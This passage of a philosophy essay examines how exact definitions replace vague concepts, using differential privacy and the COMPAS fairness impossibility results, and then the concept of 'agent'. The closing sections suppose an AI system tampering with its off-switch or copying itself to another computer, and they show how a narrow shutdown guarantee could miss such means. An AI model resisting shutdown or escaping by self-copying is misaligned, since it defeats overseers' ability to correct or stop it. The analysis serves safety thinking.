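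In *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other researchers co-signed, Dwork (2026) replies that coarse figures can be useless locally and still reveal secrets. For example, suppose a town has three firms, and an agency publishes only the total number of employees for each pair. If A and B together employ 30 people, A and C 40, and B and C 50, these totals add up to 120 and count everyone twice. The three firms therefore employ 60 people, and A employs 60 − 50 = 10. The post also attributes the ban to politics and quotes a think tank's complaint that differential privacy would hide individuals' citizenship status.

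The two sides disagree about how much accuracy to give up for differential privacy, and perhaps about how much the secrets matter, but not about what the definition requires. With the definition, people can calculate how much accuracy they lose for a given level of protection, but they still have to decide whether the protection is worth the loss.

### Two exact versions of fairness

Courts in some American states use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica studied one such system, COMPAS, and concluded that it was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied correctly that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

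*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the criteria behind them. A score is calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. For a high or low rating, the closest equivalent is equal precision, where precision is the share of people rated high who reoffend. The rival criterion, equal error rates, requires both groups to have the same false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders rated high) and the same miss rate (the share of reoffenders rated low).

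If p is the base rate, meaning the share of a group who reoffend, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose that the precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. The last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.2. The false positive rates are therefore 1 × 0.2 = 20% and 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%. Counting people gives the same result:

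| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, high rating | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffend, low rating | 100 | 40 |
| Don't reoffend, high rating | 100 | 40 |
| Don't reoffend, low rating | 400 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

We could raise the second group's false positive rate to 20% by giving high ratings to 120 more of its non-reoffenders. But then only 160 of the group's 320 people with high ratings would reoffend, so precision for the group would fall to 50%. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take the group's high ratings less seriously.

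In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. No version of the system could have met both criteria for these defendants unless its predictions were perfect.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their first condition is a stronger form of calibration: in each group, a share v of the people with score v reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

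The reason is fairly simple. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x that of non-reoffenders. By calibration, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, and therefore

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, this can hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Approximate fairness doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score that comes close to meeting all three conditions must come close to one of the two exceptions. These results hold whether a computer or a judge produces the scores.

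### Why exactness produced rivals

Each criterion preserves something people ordinarily expect of a fair procedure. Calibration lets a judge treat people with the same score alike. Equal error rates mean that people who behave alike run the same risk of a wrong rating. In everyday discussion, people can easily want both without noticing that they conflict. Chouldechova defines another criterion, that equal shares of each group should get a high rating. She finds it hard to justify for predicting crime, though it may suit hiring or admissions.

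Which criterion matters more seems to depend on what people do with the scores. If a court added ten months to the sentence of anyone with a high rating, non-reoffenders in the example would serve an extra 2 months on average in the first group and 0.5 months in the second. If a high rating instead brought help finding a job, the same gap in false positive rates would favour the first group. Chouldechova therefore calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

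Fairness had most of the same advantages as privacy. Ratings and outcomes are easy to count, courts needed an answer, and nearly everyone would call it unfair to add points to a score because of a defendant's race. Researchers still ended up with several definitions, and the impossibility results suggest why. Privacy researchers had a strong reason to abandon Dalenius's standard, because no useful database could meet it. But a score can meet either fairness criterion on its own, so neither side had as strong a reason to abandon its criterion. The fact that fairness is an evaluative concept can't be the whole explanation, since "algorithm" is not evaluative and also has competing definitions.

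The exact definitions multiplied the options, but without them nobody could have proved that the two demands conflict, and people might have gone on looking for a score that satisfied everyone.

### Whether exact definitions change the subject

Strawson objected in 1963 that to replace an ordinary concept with an exact one is not to solve a typical philosophical problem but "to change the subject". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness and ambiguity of ordinary words, so they may disappear when we state them more clearly, and a better problem may take their place. He also denied that ordinary language has any special authority, because people could have grown up with a very different language, and because exact languages developed so gradually that any sharp line between them and ordinary language is arbitrary.

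The argument about COMPAS supports Carnap. ProPublica and Northpointe seemed to contradict each other about whether the system was biased, but the contradiction disappears once we separate their criteria for bias. We still have to ask which criterion a court should use, but that is a clear, ordinary moral question.

Strawson's objection is stronger against differential privacy. If Alice complains that a study let her insurer guess her state of health, telling her that the study was differentially private doesn't answer her complaint. She may be asking both whether taking part exposed her and whether insurers should be free to use such findings. The definition covers only the first question, though the second is also clear. So Carnap's reply works when the old question was confused, but not when the new concept omits part of what people were asking.

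Two philosophers have since argued that two of Carnap's criteria, similarity and fruitfulness, conflict. Similarity requires the explicatum to match the explicandum, but fruitfulness requires it to differ in some way, because a perfect match would tell us nothing new. They think Carnap should accept the mismatch, because he wanted better concepts rather than accurate descriptions of the old ones.

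Privacy is a good example of a concept made exact without all the preconditions. Dalenius's standard is closer to the everyday idea than differential privacy is, but no useful database can meet it. Differential privacy has led to many theorems and working systems. Each exact criterion for fairness leaves out something that people value, and researchers had to separate the criteria before they could prove that they conflict.

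But calculability suggests that the tension between similarity and fruitfulness need not be severe. The exact definition was very fruitful, and it also picked out the functions that logicians already had in mind. That similarity made the definition fruitful, because Turing's proof would not have answered Hilbert's question without it. An explicatum can describe its cases in a new way without changing which cases it covers. People have to trade similarity for fruitfulness mainly when the old concept has requirements that conflict with each other or that nothing useful can meet.

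### Replacing "agent" with a narrower guarantee

One way to deal with "agent" is to replace it with a narrower guarantee, as Dwork and colleagues did with privacy. For example, instead of deciding whether an AI system has the goal of staying switched on, developers could compare pairs of situations that differ only in whether the system has learned that someone plans to switch it off. They could then require the probability that it tampers with the switch to be at most e^ε times as high when it knows of the plan as when it doesn't. With ε = 0.1, a system that tampers once in a million times when it doesn't know of the plan could tamper at most about 1.1 times in a million when it does.

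This guarantee has a gap similar to the one in Alice's case, because it limits only the difference that one piece of information makes. A system that always disables its switch would pass with ε = 0, so developers would need a separate limit on how often it tampers with the switch. They would also have to estimate these probabilities from tests, whereas in randomized response we know them because we know how the coins behave.

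The larger loss is generality, because a system that leaves the switch alone but copies itself to another computer would also pass. Developers could add copying to the list of forbidden actions, and then whatever they thought of next. If they knew the system had the goal of staying switched on, they could expect it to use means nobody had listed. A narrower guarantee can be worth having, but it would protect people only against dangers the developers had already described.

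### Splitting "agent" into several concepts

The other way is to split the concept, as researchers did with fairness. They could define four properties separately: whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects, how well a goal predicts its behaviour, whether it compares plans, and whether it keeps itself in existence. A goal predicts the behaviour of the robot mouse with a fixed table very well, but the mouse doesn't adapt. Researchers could report both results without having to decide whether the mouse is really an agent.

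Splitting should cause less conflict here than it did with fairness. No theorem prevents one system from having all four properties, and people have them all to some degree. Researchers could report all four results without choosing between them, much as Carnap kept two concepts of confirmation.

If "agent" were split into separate concepts, people would lose some convenient inferences. Someone who learns that an AI system compares plans may now call it an agent, remember that animals usually protect themselves, and conclude that it will resist being switched off. With separate concepts, she would need evidence for each step. That is an improvement if machines often have some of these properties without the others. But if the properties go together for a reason, such as that staying in existence helps with most plans, people using separate definitions would miss the connection until someone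 proved it.

A split would also make it easier for a company to report only the measure on which its product looks harmless, just as Northpointe could point to the criterion that COMPAS met. And some questions need a single answer. A court that has to decide whether a company or its AI system made a contract can't do much with four scores unless a law specifies which one counts.
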